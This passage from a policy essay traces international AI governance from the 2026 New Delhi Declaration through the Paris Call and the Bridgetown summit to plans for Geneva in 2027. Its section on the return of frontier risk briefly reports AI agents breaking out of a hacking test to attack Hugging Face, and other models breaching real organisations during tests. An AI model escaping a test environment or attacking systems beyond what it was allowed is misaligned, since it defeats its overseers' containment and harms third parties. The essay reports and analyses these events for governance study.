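This paragraph of the declaration came with one practical project, the Trusted AI Commons, which is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note, that countries can adapt to their own needs. It could help a government that has no testing institute. It is also the nearest thing to a safety commitment in the declaration, but no government or company has to contribute to it. The declaration doesn't mention the second International AI Safety Report, which came out two weeks before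 the summit.

The table applies the eight categories used earlier for the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. "Named" and "implied" have the same meanings as before.

| Danger | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Absent | Implied at most: "potential security aspects" |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent |
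| Disinformation | Named | Absent |
| Market concentration | Named | Implied: "access to AI resources" |
| Jobs | Named | Implied: "reskilling" |
| Energy use | Named | Named: "growing demands of AI on energy" |
| Digital divides | Named | Implied: "affordable connectivity" |

The Paris signatories had named five of these dangers, and the New Delhi signatories named one. The New Delhi declaration also left out human rights, gender equality and the United Nations, all of which had appeared in the Paris statement. India therefore followed France on frontier risk and omitted more than France had on nearly every other subject. Wildeford had predicted in February 2025 that India would repeat the French mistakes by default, and judging by the declaration alone, he was right.

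### Who endorsed the declaration

The Indian government's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a total of 88 when the summit closed, so the list grew afterwards.

The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Of the six Bletchley signatories missing from the Paris list, only Türkiye did not endorse it. Nigeria, which had signed at both Bletchley and Paris, did not endorse it either. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration, compared with seven in Paris.

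This text had the broadest membership of any in the series and contained the least about danger. Governments don't always have to leave out the dangers to reach wide agreement, since the United States and China had both accepted a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that officials in Brussels received a revised draft on 10 February, nine days before leaders met in New Delhi, so the text did not catch European governments by surprise. All 27 EU member states endorsed the final version, including those that had signed much stronger language at Bletchley and Seoul.

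### What the endorsements suggest about 2025

The New Delhi text helps test the explanations for the American and British refusals in Paris, because it shows what both governments were willing to sign a year later.

The American case is fairly clear. Unnamed sources had reported objections to words like "inclusive" and "sustainable" and to multilateral governance. The New Delhi Declaration contains none of those words, nor the promise to protect "information integrity", which Vance would have disliked. It refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty" and discusses energy as a matter of efficiency. This makes the reported objections more credible than they were in 2025. The United States also appeared on a list with China, Russia and Iran this time, which counts against the idea that China's signature kept it out in Paris.

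The American view of global governance had not softened. TechPolicy.Press reported that the US delegation came to New Delhi with an agenda of "domination" and described AI as a race against China. The United States could hold that view and still sign the summit text because the text required nothing of it. Washington may also have wanted to please its Indian hosts.

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The New Delhi Declaration does less than that statement on both global governance and national security, the two subjects Downing Street complained about in 2025. An official could argue that the declaration cannot be unclear about governance because it leaves the subject out. That argument does not apply to national security, where the declaration has only two vague uses of the word "security". If national security had been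 the decisive objection in Paris, Britain should have refused to endorse the New Delhi text too.

The suspicion that Britain followed Washington looks somewhat stronger after New Delhi, because Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, but this isn't proof. The unnamed source who called the Paris wording "too restrictive" could point out that the Indian text restricts nobody. Ministers may also have decided that staying out had done Britain more harm than good.

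### Proposals to reform the series

France and India could change the summits' focus because each host largely sets its own agenda. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed limiting that freedom. They considered three possible scopes for the series: the safety of advanced AI alone, advanced AI with its opportunities, or advanced AI with many other topics. They recognised that a purely safety-focused series might seem too negative, but warned that the third option, which they identified with France, could draw the summits into wider disputes such as those over social media.

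Their own plan had six main parts:

- **Scope.** Advanced AI would stay at the centre, and hosts could add other subjects around it.
- **Participants.** A first track, for leading AI countries and laboratories, would deal with governing advanced AI. A second track, open to many more countries, would discuss AI in the public interest.
- **Hosts.** First-track countries would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, with rotation between regions where possible.
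- **Agenda.** The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", and a first-track committee would keep a roadmap covering several years.
- **Secretariat.** A small, semi-permanent team would stay on from one summit to the next, while each host added its own staff. The memo does not recommend a fully independent secretariat.
- **Frequency.** Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

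An interim meeting would have been an obvious place to review the companies' safety frameworks and the risk thresholds that ministers had not produced. The committee would have made it difficult for one host to drop loss of control as a topic. But hosts would have kept final authority over what their summit produced, so France could still have issued much the same statement.

The plan is seriously weak on inclusion, because only first-track countries could host summits or choose the hosts. Most of the world would be excluded from the role India had just used to broaden the series. The memo also gives the leading laboratories a seat in the more important track, and two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind. Developers should be included because they know their models best, but a laboratory's employees are not neutral judges of whether laboratories should have a seat.

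Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) instead proposed a framework for safety and governance centred on the United Nations. Their report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, was written for the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China. They worried that countries' efforts were becoming fragmented. Their approach addresses the complaint about membership but gives up the advantages of a small group.

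In July 2026, in Geneva, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance, one of the two bodies that the Paris signatories had promised to support. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for about forty of those countries, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti asked governments to recognise the threats from AI, and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. These are real dangers, but not frontier risks. His speech suggests that moving the talks to the UN would not by itself put frontier risk back at the top of the agenda, though one speech doesn't show what the whole meeting discussed.

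One part of the memo's plan, having two hosts lined up in advance, came about informally. In New Delhi the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host in 2027 and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

### Frontier risk returns to diplomacy

France was already turning its attention back to frontier risk in the spring of 2026. When Macron met the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, on 1 April, the two governments stressed the need to cooperate more deeply on the safety and security risks that AI models could bring. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), Macron also supported Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit in Japan.

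In June 2026 France hosted the G7 at Évian. Leaders met the heads of AI laboratories at a lunch on "safe, rapid and effective deployment", SecurityWeek reported. Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI. According to WGAU Radio (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up rules, and said that safety should not be left to technology companies. He had praised the very different energy of the Paris summit sixteen months earlier.

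A dispute over access overshadowed the meeting. Anthropic had just taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with the US order, though it thought the government's concern did not justify doing so. SecurityWeek reported that the affair had deepened European distrust of American dominance in AI. Some of the new European interest in joint rules therefore probably came from concern about dependence on the United States, as well as about what the models could do.

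In July, agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

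Four diplomatic or political moves followed in September:

- **The laboratories' appeals.** On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two were only proposals.
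- **The Security Council.** Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). A briefing puts governments under no obligation.
- **The United States and China.** After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. On 25 September Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They had agreed to talk, but had announced no shared limits on AI development.
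- **The White House accord.** On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the law provides no way to enforce it.

The US–China talks matter most for the summit series, because the two countries had not both signed a summit text on frontier risk since Bletchley. The White House accord resembles the Seoul commitments but adds an auditor.

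### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the first day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought about fifty people together at the Élysée and by video. The meeting ended with a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was signed by six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

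The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which is close to the tone of February 2025. The second paragraph departs from that tone. In the English text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders" and that no single state, company or organisation could manage all the risks.

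ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers would set up a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the network of testing institutes. They would pay particular attention to malicious use in cyberattacks, biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, and loss of control. These include the three frontier dangers that governments had omitted in Paris 21 months earlier. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository.

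They promised to strengthen early warnings of incidents, including possible loss of control, and to study whether incidents require a dedicated international mechanism. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and said they would clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders. Developers promised to report known risks publicly, help qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and build in ways to shut the models down.

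The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to gather company commitments for a coordinated international response. That is generous, since companies had made more exact promises at Seoul. Stanciuc notes that the Paris Call sets no shared risk limits, so the thresholds ministers had planned at Seoul were still missing. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

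The Paris Call also lacks important signatories. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" at the meeting, but the United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Nor did China, Google or Meta. Yet Google and Meta had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, while Mistral, which signed the Paris Call, had not, so signing appears to be a poor guide to which companies have done detailed work on safety.

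Britain took part but was not among the six countries. Its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and wanted to put AI at the forefront of the British G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reported. Britain might have been expected to sign the Paris Call early, because it deals with the security questions that Britain had found neglected in 2025. But Britain's absence in the first days is weak evidence of any objection, since Japan, a close partner of France on the subject, was also missing from the list and the declaration remained open to new signatures.

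### A safety summit in Barbados

Two weeks later the United Nations and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The last meeting in the main series with "safety" in its title had been Bletchley. A small Caribbean state was now hosting a summit on frontier risk, a subject the French had treated as remote from the needs of poorer countries.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the meeting for an international framework with independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He cited recent cyberattacks and warnings from leading developers about existential risks. He wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, share lessons from serious incidents, and learn to test AI systems in local conditions. He also proposed a global fund to build countries' abilities. Euronews'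 *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he asked governments to act within a year. They had not yet agreed to do so.

### Plans for the Geneva summit

The next meeting in the series falls within Guterres's deadline. Switzerland will hold it at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with AI for Good, a yearly UN-backed event on uses of AI. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

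Safety is therefore on the agenda, but only as the second priority and in its broadest sense. A summit on "safe use" could discuss biological weapons or loss of control, but it could also discuss only chatbots and consumer protection. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the second priority as "reliable and responsible development", without the word "safe". The difference may come from translation. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

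The Swiss have some advantages as hosts. Their appointed delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, is a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN and has run a large scientific body for many governments. They also want stable processes for international dialogue, which is close to what Velasco and colleagues had asked for. Running costs are only about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government says sponsors will have no undue influence. Rösti has said that governance should be "operational" and that developing countries must be able to take part.

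Switzerland announced these priorities in the summer, before the September appeals and the Paris Call. It faced some domestic pressure to aim higher. On 25 November, the parliamentarian Gerhard Andrey argued that the summit must produce results and not just a nice group photo (Andrey 2026, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*).

### The prediction of a crisis

In February 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mowshowitz both suggested that a serious incident might bring governments back to frontier risk. The order of events in 2026 gives this suggestion considerable support. AI agents attacked real organisations in July, the laboratories called for a slower pace in September, and by the end of November the Security Council, the White House, the Chinese government, the French presidency and the UN secretary-general had all taken up the subject.

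Not all of it followed from the incidents, however, because governments had begun to worry about improving capabilities before anything went badly wrong. France and Japan had stressed model risks in April, and the G7 had discussed them in June with the laboratory heads present. The American order to Anthropic also came before the July attack, and responded to what the models might be used for.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected countries to cooperate first against criminals and terrorists. The attacks came instead from the laboratories' own AI systems, during tests meant to make them safer, but the United States and China still agreed on a channel for incidents. The talks of late 2026 resembled the separate process he had recommended for the most advanced models, but they had no common forum or membership.

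Mowshowitz had warned that governments would act in a hurry and without prior agreements. Only 17 days separated Amodei's essay from the voluntary White House accord. Mowshowitz was too pessimistic about expertise, because the testing institutes had survived and the signatories of the Paris Call could assign work to an existing network. He was more accurate about agreements, because governments had no shared thresholds to apply when the incidents came.
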